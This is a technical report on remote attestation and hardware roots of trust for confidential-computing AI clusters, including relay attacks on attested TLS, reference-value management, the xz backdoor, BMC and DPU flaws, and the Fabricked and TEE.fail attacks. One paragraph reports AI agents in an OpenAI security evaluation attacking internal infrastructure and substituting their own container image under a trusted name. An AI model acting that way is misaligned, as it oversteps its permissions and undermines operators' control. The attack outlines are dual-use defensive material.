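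### Seven attempts to bind evidence to a connection

TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, begins with a *handshake* in which the two sides agree on a shared secret and the server proves its identity with a certificate and a signature. *Attested TLS* adds evidence about the server's software. It is mainly used with confidential VMs, where the processor or its firmware, rather than a TPM, signs the evidence. The evidence has a field for data chosen by the server, much like the field that holds the random number in a TPM quote.

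Some designs send attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that this permits a *diversion attack*, in which an attacker steers the client to a different server. The client learns that the server runs approved software, but not whose server it is.

Relay attacks remain possible even after a fix for diversion. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, tested seven choices for the data field when the server sends its evidence during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. The property they wanted was

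`Client(ev, x) and Server(ev, y) ⇒ x = y`

This property requires that if a client accepts evidence `ev` on a connection with secret `x`, and the genuine server issued that evidence on a connection with secret `y`, then `x` and `y` are the same. They tested the property for three secrets: the initial shared secret, the key for the client's handshake messages, and the key for the client's application data. The last matters most because it protects the data the client wants to send, such as a decryption key.

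| Data in the evidence | Where developers used it |
|---|---|
| 1. Random number from the TLS handshake | Meta's AI system, before a change of specification |
| 2. Random number chosen for attestation | None listed |
| 3. Early exporter, a value derived from the client's opening message | None listed |
| 4. Server's public key | None listed |
| 5. Items 2 and 3 | None listed |
| 6. Items 2 and 4 | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated specification |
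| 7. Items 2, 3 and 4 | An earlier IETF proposal |

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) reports that all seven allowed relay attacks. With the first, the attacker forwards the client's random number to a genuine server and returns that server's evidence to the client, as node A did above.

Using only the server's public key stops that simple relay, because the attacker cannot complete the handshake without the private key. An attacker who steals that key can still sign the handshake and use the genuine server's evidence.

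According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), an attacker exploiting the flaw in Cocos AI must first extract the temporary private key through physical access, a side channel (such as a leak through timing or power use) or a flaw in how the processor runs instructions ahead of time. The record rates the Cocos AI flaw 7.5 out of 10. Its description lists version 0.8.2 as affected and reports no patch, but its machine-readable data lists 0.8.2 as the fixed version. An operator who relied on an automatic scan could wrongly conclude that 0.8.2 was safe.

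Stealing a server's private key also defeats ordinary TLS, but clients use attestation to get assurance that a certificate alone does not provide. Sardar and colleagues also point out that the key can leak through a bug in the server's code, or that someone else may have it because they supplied it to the server. If the evidence depended on the connection's own secret, a stolen signing key would not be enough for the attack. The client would reject the genuine server's evidence because it would be tied to the server's connection with the attacker.

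Sardar and colleagues' paper passed peer review at ESORICS, a European security conference, and several vendors have acknowledged the attacks. Their broader claim that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing has less support. They compare severity scores, but two of the hardware attacks in the comparison have no score. They also count 14 published advisories and vulnerability records, but some describe other mistakes, including policies that failed to detect substituted software images and a verifier that could accept evidence with an empty data field.

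### Proposed remedies

Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake. The server first proves its identity in the normal way, and both sides finish agreeing on keys. The server then produces evidence tied to that connection. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for this, based on an existing way to send certificates over an open TLS connection.

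The key for application data depends on handshake messages that the server sends after its certificate, so attestation evidence sent with the certificate cannot include that key. Sardar and colleagues conclude that attestation during the handshake can at best be bound to the key for handshake messages. Evidence made before the handshake is weaker still, and an attacker could replay it in the design that Sardar (2025) analysed.

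If attestation happens during the handshake, the client learns the result before the connection opens. But if it happens afterwards, the client can still hold back its data until the check passes. It can also ask for new evidence later without reconnecting, which is useful for jobs that run for weeks.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) instead proves which organisation a machine belongs to. It argues that binding the server's certificate into the evidence already stops simple relays, so the remaining danger comes from machines that an attacker can physically reach. Such proof helps against diversion to a machine in an attacker's own lab. It helps less against relay, because OSV also lists ways to extract keys without physical access.

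Having to change existing software is another obstacle to remote attestation. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* presents TLSLatch, which adds attestation to a TLS session without changes to the application, its TLS library or its certificates. Its developers tested it on a confidential VM with three kinds of client.

No IETF standard yet specifies how to combine attestation with TLS. The charter of the IETF's working group on attested TLS forbids changes to existing TLS messages or to how TLS derives keys. *SEAT Use Cases* (2026), the group's statement of its security goals, requires evidence to be bound to the specific connection and advises that attestation supplement server authentication rather than replace it. As of September 2026, this was the only document the group had adopted, according to the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation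 Transport (seat)*. The two proposals, one for attestation during the handshake and one for attestation after it, were still individual drafts and shared four authors.

### Giving the verdict force

A node that fails attestation can keep running unless another system withholds something it needs. That system should be on a different machine, since altered software on the node could ignore an instruction to shut down.

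- **Scheduling.** Kubernetes places jobs only on nodes that have passed. This keeps new jobs away from a bad node, but does nothing about data already there.
- **Certificates.** A node needs a certificate to connect to storage and to other nodes, and the operator issues one only after a pass. Other machines then refuse connections from a node without one.
- **Decryption keys.** The weights are in encrypted form on disk, and the key service releases the key only after a pass. A node that fails may have the file but cannot read it.

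Withholding the decryption key protects weights most strongly because it still works if an attacker gets around the scheduler and copies the file. Birkholz and colleagues list the same arrangement as a use case, although their example is a manufacturer protecting a model on devices it has sold. They also describe a timer in protected hardware that forces a reboot unless it regularly receives fresh verdicts. This could recover a machine where malware is blocking updates.

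The verdict can reach the relying party in two ways. In the *background-check model*, the node gives its evidence to the relying party, which sends it to the verifier and gets the verdict back. In the *passport model*, the node gets a signed verdict from the verifier and shows it to each relying party. A passport reduces the load on the verifier, but the node can keep showing it after the node's state has changed, so the passport needs a short expiry time.

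The operator also has to decide what happens if the verifier is unavailable. Refusing every node could stop the cluster, while accepting every node would give an attacker a reason to take the verifier offline. Short-lived passports let nodes keep working through a brief outage.

### When a later verdict fails

Suppose the verifier checks the example node every 10 minutes. The node passes, gets a certificate valid for 60 minutes, and then restarts with an altered kernel. The next check fails and the operator stops renewing the certificate, but the existing one may still be valid for most of an hour. If the certificate service relies on the latest stored verdict instead of requesting a new check, it could issue the certificate almost 10 minutes after the last pass. The altered node could use that certificate until nearly 70 minutes after the pass.

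Revoking the certificate can shorten this period, but only if other machines check for revocation. Many programs check a certificate only when a connection opens, so the operator also has to close existing connections. Running jobs need separate action, because marking a Kubernetes node as closed to new jobs doesn't stop the current ones.

The operator cannot take back a decryption key after releasing it to a node, because altered software on a node that has the key and the encrypted weights can copy both. Changing the key protects files encrypted afterwards, but the old key still opens any copy of the old file. The operator can limit the loss by using a different key for each model and releasing only the keys that a job needs. After a failure that suggests tampering, the safe assumption is that the attacker has everything the released keys protected.

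A node's TPM can release a key stored in it whenever the PCRs have certain values, without contacting the verifier. If the operator later rejects a kernel because of a flaw such as GhostLock, a node that boots the old kernel can still get the key. The operator has to replace the stored key or change the conditions for releasing it, as well as update the verifier.

The right response depends on why a node failed attestation. If the operator has just removed a vulnerable kernel from the accepted list, hundreds of nodes may fail at once although their software has not changed. These nodes need a new kernel, but their failures alone are not evidence of a break-in. A single node with an unknown bootloader is more alarming, and the operator should cut off its access before investigating.

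## Reference values: deciding which software was intended

A verifier passes a node when the node's measurements match the reference values, which are the measurements the operator has decided to accept. A match shows that the node loaded the same software that produced the reference values. If someone had already tampered with that software, the verifier will pass nodes that load the tampered version and reject clean ones. The evidence for premise 3, that the node loaded what the operator intended, is therefore only as reliable as the operator's method of choosing the values.

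### Where the values come from

An operator can record the values a machine reports the first time it boots and accept them from then on. This is called *trust on first use*. It needs no help from suppliers, and it works even for registers whose values are hard to predict, such as those that depend on which cards are in the server. A later match shows that the measured software hasn't changed since the first boot, but it may already have been bad then.

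Values published by a vendor let the operator detect tampering that happened before the first boot, as long as the attacker could not also change the published list. In *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (2026), a draft by Spina, Warner and colleagues from the research organisation MITRE and two companies, the platform vendor sets the accepted values for the kernel, the operating system and the monitoring software, and a customer cannot override them. This stops an insider at the customer who has valid rights to deploy software from approving a modified kernel. But a customer who learns of a flaw in the vendor's kernel may have to wait for the vendor to withdraw that kernel.

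An operator who builds the software can calculate the reference values before any node boots it. In the toy register from the section on measured boot, the clean firmware and bootloader bring the value to 569. If the operator builds a new kernel with measurement 91, the final value will be (31 × 569 + 91) mod 9973, which is 7757. A node that reports 7757 on its first boot has loaded that build, and the operator can establish this without assuming that the node was clean.

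Few operators build their own server firmware, so most need to combine reference values from different sources. The example node might use the server maker's values for firmware, the operator's own values for the kernel image, and values recorded at first boot for the registers that depend on its cards.

### Approval in NVIDIA's Infra Controller

NVIDIA's Infra Controller, the source of the Dell boot log described earlier, relies on trust on first use. NVIDIA's documentation states that this approach assumes a machine is uncompromised when the controller first detects it.

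The controller groups machines into *profiles* by manufacturer, product name and firmware version. One example is a Lenovo ThinkSystem SR670 V2 with firmware U8E122J-1.51. Each profile can have several *bundles*, which are sets of reference values. A new server goes through these steps:

1. The server boots scout, which sends the certificate of the TPM's endorsement key.
2. The controller checks the certificate and sends a challenge.
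3. The TPM solves the challenge, and scout returns the answer with the PCR values.
4. The controller saves these values as a report. It finds the server's profile, or creates one, and looks for a matching bundle.
5. If a bundle matches, the server passes and scout receives the certificates it needs for further communication with the controller.
6. If none matches, the controller looks for a rule that approves new values automatically. It checks for a rule covering this machine or the whole site, then for one covering the profile. If it finds one, it turns the report into a new bundle. Otherwise the server fails.

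Without certificates, a failed server can do little more than try to register again, which it does once a minute for ten years.

By default the controller approves nothing, so an administrator has to act before the first server can pass. The administrator can accept a particular report or approve a machine or profile once. Either way, the controller creates one bundle and checks later boots against it. The administrator can also make the approval permanent, but then a server with an altered kernel passes too, because the controller turns the new values it reports into another bundle.

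NVIDIA's example of how to "accept anything" is a permanent site-wide rule, and NVIDIA advises caution. The example also restricts the new bundles to PCRs 0, 3, 5 and 6. Of these four, only PCR 0 measured any software in the Dell log, and that software was all firmware. An administrator who later deletes the rule but keeps the bundles will still accept any kernel, because no bundle includes a register that depends on the kernel.

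NVIDIA is more careful with the TPM manufacturers' certificates, which administrators must install by hand so that a person can confirm they come from a reputable source. An administrator who approves a first measurement has no similar source to check it against.

### A server that arrives compromised

Suppose an operator buys 40 identical servers and an intruder alters the main firmware of one before delivery. The first block of firmware is intact and records the altered code correctly, so this server's PCR 0 value differs from that of the other 39.

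If a clean server joins first and the administrator approves the profile once, the altered server fails. If the altered server joins first, its values become the bundle and the 39 clean servers fail. An administrator who investigates will probably find the altered server. One who assumes the difference is harmless can approve a second bundle, and then all 40 pass. A permanent approval also lets all 40 pass, without anyone making that mistake.

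Comparing the servers with each other can't reveal tampering if the intruder altered all 40 in the same way, for instance at the factory, because they will still match. The operator would need a value from outside the batch, ideally from the firmware's vendor.

NVIDIA's controller can also export the accepted values from one site and import them at another. An operator could use this to check new servers against values recorded before an intruder had access to them. But if one of the old values came from a compromised machine, the operator copies the bad value to the new site.

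Even a perfect set of bundles would cover only scout and the firmware beneath it, because the controller does not check a server while a tenant is using it. Verifying the tenant's kernel requires separate reference values and a verifier that checks the server after it has booted the tenant's system.

### Updates and unstable registers

A one-line security fix causes a mismatch just as a backdoor does. To update a cluster, an operator has to add the new reference value, update the nodes, and then remove the old value. If the operator forgets the last step, an attacker can start the old kernel, with its known flaws, and still pass verification.

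The number of reference values grows quickly during an update. Suppose a cluster has three firmware versions, two arrangements of network cards and four kernels. If each reference value covers the whole set of registers, as an NVIDIA bundle normally does, the operator may need 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 values. Keeping a separate list for each register reduces this to 3 + 2 + 4 = 9, but the verifier will then accept combinations that nobody has tested, such as the newest kernel on the oldest firmware.

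Ignoring the register that depends on the network cards would halve the 24 sets to 12, but the operator would then miss a malicious driver on a card. NVIDIA suggests studying past reports to see which registers are stable enough to use. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but a register's stability is a poor guide to its importance. For example, the kernel's register changes with every kernel update, yet it is one of the last that an operator should ignore.

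A verifier can avoid some of this work by checking the entries in the event log instead of the final register value. If moving a card to another slot changes only the order of the measurements, the log still has the same entries, and a verifier with a reference value for each one can accept either order. The operator then needs a reference value for every driver.

Spina and colleagues use minimum versions for firmware and GPU drivers. A rule such as "this version or later" stays valid through many updates and blocks downgrades to older, flawed versions, but it also accepts any later version the vendor signs, including a bad one. For container images, they require exact matches.

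### From source code to an accepted hash

An operator that calculates reference values from its own build has to trust the build system, which turns source code into the files that nodes run. The build system can sign each file it produces so nobody can substitute a file from elsewhere. But an intruder who takes over the build system can get malicious files signed too.

*Build provenance* is a signed statement of how a file was built. It normally identifies the file by its hash, the exact version of the source code, and the build system. An operator can use it to reject a kernel built on a developer's laptop or from unreviewed source. The build system usually writes the statement itself, so an intruder who controls that system may be able to issue a false one.

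With a *reproducible build*, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. This takes some effort because build tools often insert the date or a folder name into the file. Two organisations can build the kernel separately and compare hashes, so an intruder would have to corrupt both builds in the same way to get a malicious kernel past them.

*Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) proposes a monitor that does this for a whole software archive. Whenever a package's source changes, the monitor rebuilds the package for every type of processor and compares the hashes with those the archive published. A mismatch raises an alarm, because the archive may have added a backdoor that is not in the source.

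Operators also need to know what went into each file. A *software bill of materials (SBOM)* lists a program's components and their versions. Spina and colleagues require a signed SBOM for each piece of deployed software, along with checks that every listed component is present in the listed version and that the machine has loaded nothing else.

### Public logs of released software

An attacker who steals a vendor's signing key can sign a malicious kernel and give it to a single customer. The signature is valid, and the vendor may never see the file. A *transparency log* makes such an attack harder to hide. It is a public list of releases that its operator can add to but cannot alter without detection. If customers accept only software in the log, the attacker has to list the malicious kernel where the vendor can find it. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues,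 2024) recommends logging every published open-source file for this reason.

Many logs arrange their entries in a tree of hashes. With four releases, A to D, the log hashes A and B together and C and D together, then hashes the two results to get a single value called the root. To prove that C is in the log, its operator supplies the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. Anyone can then recompute the root from C. For a million releases, the proof needs only about 20 hashes. Removing or changing any release would change the root.

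A dishonest log operator could still show one root to the victim and a different root to everyone else, so users need a way to compare the roots they receive.

A log makes a release visible, but somebody still has to examine the release to determine whether it is safe. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) acknowledges this limit and proposes transparency as a complement to attestation, which can confirm that the intended software is running but can't rule out flaws or backdoors in it.

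### Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the 2024 design of a server system for AI requests that Apple's devices can't handle alone. In this design, the user's device enforces a transparency log.

Apple publishes an append-only log of the measurements of all code that runs on the servers. Before sending a request, the device checks the attested measurements of the available servers and encrypts the request's key only for those whose measurements match a release in the log. A server running unlisted software can't read the request, even if Apple signed that software.

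Apple also promises to publish the software image of every production build within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant updates are available. A new release could therefore handle requests for weeks before outsiders can examine it. Apple could still release a build with a backdoor, but it could not later remove that build's log entry without detection.

In October 2024, Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced tools for checking the log's consistency, downloading each release and running it in a virtual machine on a Mac. Apple also released source code for the program that enforces the log on users' devices, but users still have to trust Apple not to weaken the check in a future update. Apple offers up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code on the servers.

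The original service ran only on Apple's own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, from June 2026, announces its extension to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. This hardware is closer to the example node's. Apple's transparency promise covers the host's firmware and operating system as well as the virtual machine that handles the request. Google Cloud says the two companies developed an open-source host stack so that outsiders could inspect it. Apple also keeps an append-only record of the hardware. At the time of the announcement, Apple was still phasing in the full protections, over a preview period that lasted through the summer.

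The flyingpenguin blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects that there is no reproducible build, so outsiders cannot confirm that the published source is what runs on a server. The objection is fair but limited. Researchers can match a server's measurements to a published image and study that image, but without a reproducible build they cannot prove which source produced it. Apple also originally promised to publish only part of the security-critical source. Reviewers have to examine the rest as compiled code, which is slower and makes a well-hidden backdoor easier to miss.

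The first release of Google's Private AI Compute, a similar service, relied on an external auditor's review of the system's design, with more attestation planned for later. An audit can find mistakes that a hash comparison would miss, but it does not let a user's device check which build is running.

### The xz backdoor

In March 2024, the software developer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins to some of his Linux machines were using too much processor time. A login attempt that should have taken 0.3 seconds took 0.8. He reported that the cause was malicious code in xz, a widely used set of compression tools (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). The code could reach the SSH server, which handles remote logins, because several Linux distributions had modified it in a way that also loaded xz's library. Anyone with the attacker's private key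 could run commands on an affected machine without logging in.

The malicious code came from one of the project's maintainers. Someone using the name Jia Tan had started contributing in 2021 and gradually gained the original maintainer's trust. Lins and colleagues found no known malicious content in the early contributions to xz. In February 2024, Jia Tan added the backdoor to the project, disguised as test files, and released version 5.6.0 the next day. The script that moved the hidden code into the finished library was in the release archive but not in the public source repository.

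Suppose that the example node's operator had built a host image with this version. Most of the checks described above would have passed it:

| Check | Result for xz 5.6.0 |
|---|---|
| Hash of the release archive | Matches, because the official archive is malicious |
| Signature | Valid, because a real maintainer made the release |
| Build provenance | Correctly names the malicious archive as the source |
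| Reproducible build from the archive | Everyone gets the same backdoor |
| Rebuild from the public repository | Gives a clean library, so the hashes differ |
| Transparency log | Lists it as a normal release |

The rebuild from the repository would have been the best clue, but people could easily have dismissed it. Release archives often contain generated files that are not in the repository, so small differences are common. The script also added the backdoor only when it detected a build of Debian or RPM packages, the two main package formats for Linux. Freund thought this was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. An engineer who compiled the malicious archive by hand would have got a clean library and might have blamed the difference on build settings.

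*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes running the build in a sandbox that isolates its phases from one another, a defence that does not depend on someone noticing a difference. In the paper's example, this would have kept the backdoor out of the library, because the hidden code was in test files, which a compiler has no need to read. An attacker who put the backdoor directly in the library's source code would not need to cross between phases, though reviewers would be more likely to see it.

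Few distributions had adopted the malicious versions when Freund found them, and most of those that had were pre-releases. After the discovery, an operator with an SBOM for each host image could find every image that contained xz 5.6.0 or 5.6.1, remove those images' reference values and identify the nodes that had booted them.

### A trusted name for the wrong image

Operators usually refer to a container image by a name and a *tag*, such as `trainer:stable`. Someone can move the tag to another image, as operators do when they publish an update. An image also has a *digest*, the hash of a file that lists the hashes of the image's contents. Changing anything in the image changes the digest.

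In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations attacked the company's internal infrastructure, including a cache that supplied container images. OpenAI confirmed that the agents caused the cache to store an image they controlled under the name of a trusted one. A machine that requested the trusted image by name could have received and run the agents' image, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload had downloaded or run it.

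The agents' image had the same trusted name as the image it replaced, so a rule that allowed images by name would have accepted both. If the job had specified a digest and the container runtime had checked it, the runtime would have rejected the agents' image under any name. Requiring the operator's signature would also have blocked that image, but it might not stop an attacker from substituting an older image that the operator had signed and later found to be flawed.

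Using digests takes more work, because the operator has to update the job's description whenever the image changes and record the digest when the image is built or reviewed. Getting the digest from the cache just before starting a job would offer no protection, because a cache holding the wrong image would return that image's digest.

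## Roots of trust: the hardware that has to be believed

Comparing measurements with reference values is useful only if the node reports its measurements accurately. Nothing in the boot chain checks the first block of firmware or the TPM. An operator could add another chip to check them, but would then have to trust that chip. Every chain of measurement therefore depends on a root of trust, which the operator has to trust for other reasons, such as a laboratory's evaluation, a published design or control over who can touch the machine.

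Premises 1 and 2, that the evidence comes from this node and is a faithful record, need three things to be true of the root:

- Its signing key is secret. Anyone with a copy can sign false PCR values on any computer, along with whatever random number the verifier sends.
- Its first code is fixed. An attacker who can change the code that makes the first measurement can record the hash of clean firmware and run something else.
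- Its registers reset only when the machine does. Otherwise, altered software could clear them and enter the measurements of a clean boot.

Attestation cannot test these conditions, because a root that breaks them can still produce a quote that passes every check.

### Where the root can be

A separate TPM is a small chip on the motherboard with its own processor, memory and keys. A flaw in the main processor does not normally expose those keys. The weak point is the wiring connecting the TPM to the rest of the board. The TPM accepts whatever measurements arrive over those wires, so someone who has opened the server may be able to send false ones. They may also be able to reset the TPM without restarting the server.

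A firmware TPM does the same job in software, on a security processor inside the main processor. This removes the exposed wiring, but the TPM shares hardware and firmware with other functions. AMD's security processor, the PSP, starts before any of the main cores and also manages confidential VMs. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) states that AMD has exclusive control of the PSP's firmware. A flaw in that firmware could affect both the TPM and the confidential VMs.

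The simplest kind of virtual TPM runs as software on the host, so the host can read its keys. The host can also save the TPM's state and restore it later, which returns the registers to their earlier values without a restart. A quote from such a TPM can reveal changes to the guest's kernel, but it cannot be trusted if an intruder controls the hypervisor. Some clouds run the virtual TPM inside the confidential VM instead, in a layer that the guest's kernel cannot reach. The tenant then needs evidence from the processor that this layer contains the right code.

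Large cloud operators have also designed their own roots of trust. Google's Titan chip sits between a server's processors and the flash memory that holds their firmware, and it checks the firmware before the server can start. Google records each chip's identity during manufacture so that it can recognise its machines later. AWS's Nitro design moves networking, storage and management onto separate cards, and a security chip on the motherboard stops the host from rewriting firmware. AWS says its staff have no way to log in to a Nitro host. These designs give the operator close control over the root of trust, but customers have to rely on the operator's description of much of how it works.

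Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed together, is an open design for a root of trust that a chipmaker can build into a processor, a GPU or a network card. Anyone can study the published circuits and firmware for flaws, but they cannot confirm from these that a factory built a particular chip to the design.

| Root of trust | Where its keys are | What the verifier has to assume |
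|---|---|---|
| Separate TPM | A chip on the motherboard | Nobody has tampered with the board |
| Firmware TPM | The main processor's security processor | No flaw in its other functions exposes the TPM |
| Virtual TPM on the host | Host memory | The hypervisor is sound and its operator honest |
| Titan or Nitro | Chips the cloud operator designed | The operator is honest and built them well |
| Caliptra | A block inside a larger chip | The chip matches the published design |

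### The management controller

Even if the root of trust is sound, other processors on the node can alter the host without going through the boot chain. The most powerful is the baseboard management controller (BMC). It controls the host's power, console and firmware, and can give the host a disk image to boot from, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026).

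The host's boot record shows some attacks from the BMC, but not others:

| What the attacker does through the BMC | What the host's boot record shows |
|---|---|
| Starts the host from another disk image | A different program in PCR 4 |
| Replaces the host's main firmware | A different PCR 0, if the first block of firmware is intact |
| Turns off protection against direct memory access (DMA) | A changed setting, if the firmware records it |
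| Changes the host's memory while it is running | Nothing |
| Replaces the BMC's own firmware | Nothing, or a different version number |

Some BMCs can reach the host's memory more easily than others. Moore, in *Lights Out*, a 2026 conference talk, reports that some of HPE's controllers can read and write it with help from a driver on the host. This is harder on the ASPEED chips in Supermicro servers, where the host's DMA protection can block access, but Moore also describes ways to turn that protection off from the BMC before the operating system starts. A verifier should therefore reject any node whose boot record shows DMA protection off.

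### Flaws in management controllers, 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, the security firm Eclypsium found a flaw that let an attacker bypass the login on AMI's MegaRAC, a widely used BMC firmware. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025) reported in June that attackers were already exploiting the flaw, which had the maximum severity score of 10.

HD Moore, co-founder of the security firm runZero, presented a much larger set of vulnerabilities in August 2026. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* gives the total as 123 confirmed across eight vendors, most of them still unpatched. Several let an attacker run code on the host without a password. One flaw lets an attacker log in as any user of OpenBMC, the open-source firmware that Supermicro's newest servers and NVIDIA's BlueField cards share. The example node has two BlueField-3 cards, so its operator would have to check the controllers inside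 those cards as well as the server's own.

Many operators also leave their BMCs reachable from the public internet. In July 2026, Lava, another security firm, found 36,872 such BMCs. Help Net Security reports that about two-thirds of them released data, before any login, that an attacker could use to guess a password offline. The protocol weakness responsible has been known since 2013. Supermicro's factory passwords are ten random capital letters, which allows about 141 trillion combinations, and Lava estimated that eight GPUs could try them all in an hour. Lava recovered the passwords of two BMCs at an American company that rents out GPU servers, and the company then closed the exposure.

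Keeping BMCs off the internet helps, but doesn't protect them from someone already on the internal network. Through flaws known before Moore's research, an attacker could get into about 12% of internal BMCs among runZero's customers without cracking a password. Including the new flaws Moore found raised that to about a third. These customers may not be typical, and runZero sells tools for finding such devices. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* advises operators to patch BMCs regularly and put them on a separate management network.

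An attack can also start on the host and move to the BMC. Many servers have an internal channel that lets the host manage its BMC without a password. If a workload breaks out of its container and gains root access, it may be able to use this channel to change the BMC. Network World advises operators to turn the channel off where they don't need it.

Malicious BMC firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the host. *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* describes two flaws from 2025 that make this possible. One exists because Supermicro did not completely fix an earlier flaw that NVIDIA had found. In June 2026, Supermicro disclosed another BMC flaw, which security testers at the GPU cloud company CoreWeave had found. An attacker with administrator rights on the BMC could use it to run commands on the underlying system.

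NVIDIA's guide to workload isolation tells operators to make sure all device firmware is in a known good state before a new tenant gets the machine. Reinstalling Linux and checking the host's PCRs would not meet this requirement. The operator also needs measurements from the BMC itself, or a way to rewrite its firmware that does not depend on the code already running there.

### DPUs and other devices with access to memory

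A DPU moves network and storage traffic in and out of the host's memory using DMA, which GPUs, drives and ordinary network cards also use. A part of the processor called the *IOMMU* can limit each device to the memory it needs. If the operator has turned the IOMMU off, malicious firmware on one of these devices may be able to read or change the kernel.

Operators sometimes relax these limits to make devices faster. On Linux, they can do this with a kernel command-line option. PCR 11 covers the command line when it is part of a unified kernel image, so an operator can approve only images with the strict setting. However, the kernel could still change how it uses the IOMMU after boot.

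In October 2026, Eclypsium worked with NVIDIA to demonstrate, on an NVIDIA system, what can happen without this protection. Eclypsium sells firmware monitoring and hardening for AI data centres and announced that it had joined NVIDIA's support programme for startups (Eclypsium, 2025). It therefore has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the problem.

The researchers changed a model's weights in memory, which made it give a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model on the altered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* reports that the attack took less than a minute. A less obvious change could make a coding model write insecure software, according to Eclypsium's report, quoted in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core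 infrastructure* (Geller, 2026).

The attacker generally needs network access to a DPU or BMC, and the operator must have disabled certain security settings. NVIDIA told CNN that the industry already knew about everything in the scenarios and that strong memory protection can block the attack. Two outside experts found the work credible, and one, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other DMA attacks.

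The demonstration is good evidence that a DPU with unrestricted memory access can change a model's answers, but it doesn't show how many clusters run with the protection off. The attack didn't need to defeat the TPM. The boot record contains no measurement of weights that a job loads later, so changing them doesn't alter any PCR.

### Fabricked

*Fabricked* is an attack on SEV-SNP, the technology behind AMD's confidential VMs. SEV-SNP's root of trust is the PSP, which measures each confidential VM and signs an attestation report. Schlüter and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed that an attacker could get the PSP to sign a report with a false measurement.

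The attacker has to control both the hypervisor and the server's main firmware, but doesn't need physical access. AMD's design assumes that both may be malicious, so SEV-SNP is meant to stop this attack.

The attack works in outline as follows:

1. SEV-SNP uses a table in main memory to control who may write to each block of memory. The PSP fills in this table when the host turns SEV-SNP on.
2. The main firmware sets some of the routes that data takes inside the processor, then asks the PSP to lock them. Malicious firmware leaves out the request.
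3. The hypervisor changes the routes so that the PSP's entries never reach the table.
4. The PSP reports success, although the table still has the attacker's contents.

The attacker can then write to memory that should be off limits, including where the PSP keeps a confidential VM's measurement. The measurement is encrypted, but the attacker can copy the encrypted measurement of a clean VM over that of an altered one. When the tenant asks for a report, the PSP signs the clean measurement. In the researchers' tests on a Zen 5 server processor, this worked every time.

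They also turned on a debugging mode in a virtual machine that had already passed attestation. This mode lets the hypervisor read and change the machine's memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, and across 1,006 tests the attack took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The virtual machine could not detect the failed attempts or the change.

The attack does not reveal the PSP's signing key. A verifier that checks the signature, the certificates and the random number will find nothing wrong, because the PSP did sign the report. Premise 2 is false because an attacker could overwrite the record before the PSP signed it.

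The researchers told AMD about the flaw in August 2025. AMD assigned it CVE-2025-54510 and published advisory AMD-SB-3034 in April 2026. The advisory lists firmware updates for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. The researchers tested only Zen 5. Tom's Hardware advises customers to ask their cloud provider whether it has installed the update. A tenant who doesn't trust the provider can check for the update itself by setting a minimum firmware version in its verifier, since SEV-SNP reports include the version.

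A month later, the same research group published *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), another attack on SEV-SNP, in which a malicious hypervisor could misdirect the PSP's memory traffic by changing the addresses of devices inside the processor. AMD issued a separate advisory. If the fix for BreakFAST came in later firmware than the Fabricked update, a tenant who had required only that update would have had to raise the minimum firmware version again.

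The example node has Intel processors, so neither attack applies to it directly. Schlüter and colleagues could not test whether Intel's TDX has a similar flaw, because Intel does not document how its processors check these routes. They cite an earlier Google Project Zero review that considered malicious firmware and found no weakness in TDX. This is some reassurance, but the reviewers also complained about missing specifications and source code.

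Measured boot could help an operator detect Fabricked on an AMD server, because the altered main firmware would change PCR 0. A tenant cannot detect the change from the SEV-SNP report, which does not cover that firmware. The tenant could also ask for the server's TPM quote, but a dishonest operator who controls the board might also have replaced the code that makes the first measurement.

### Extracting keys through physical access

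Three attacks published in autumn 2025, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, target the connection between a processor and its memory. The attacker places a small device called an *interposer* between the two. WireTap and TEE.fail use it to observe encrypted data as it passes. They work because the encryption is deterministic, which means that writing the same data to the same address always produces the same encrypted result. An attacker who watches for repeated results can learn about the data and eventually recover a key.

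WireTap extracted a signing key from Intel's SGX, an older technology that protects individual programs, on a server with DDR4 memory. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the cost at under $1,000 and the time at under 45 minutes.

TEE.fail, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, was the first such attack on DDR5, the memory in current servers. The Hacker News (2025) reports that TEE.fail extracted keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. It also used stolen keys to defeat NVIDIA's confidential computing for GPUs, so that a job could run without protection while the attestation falsely showed that it was protected.

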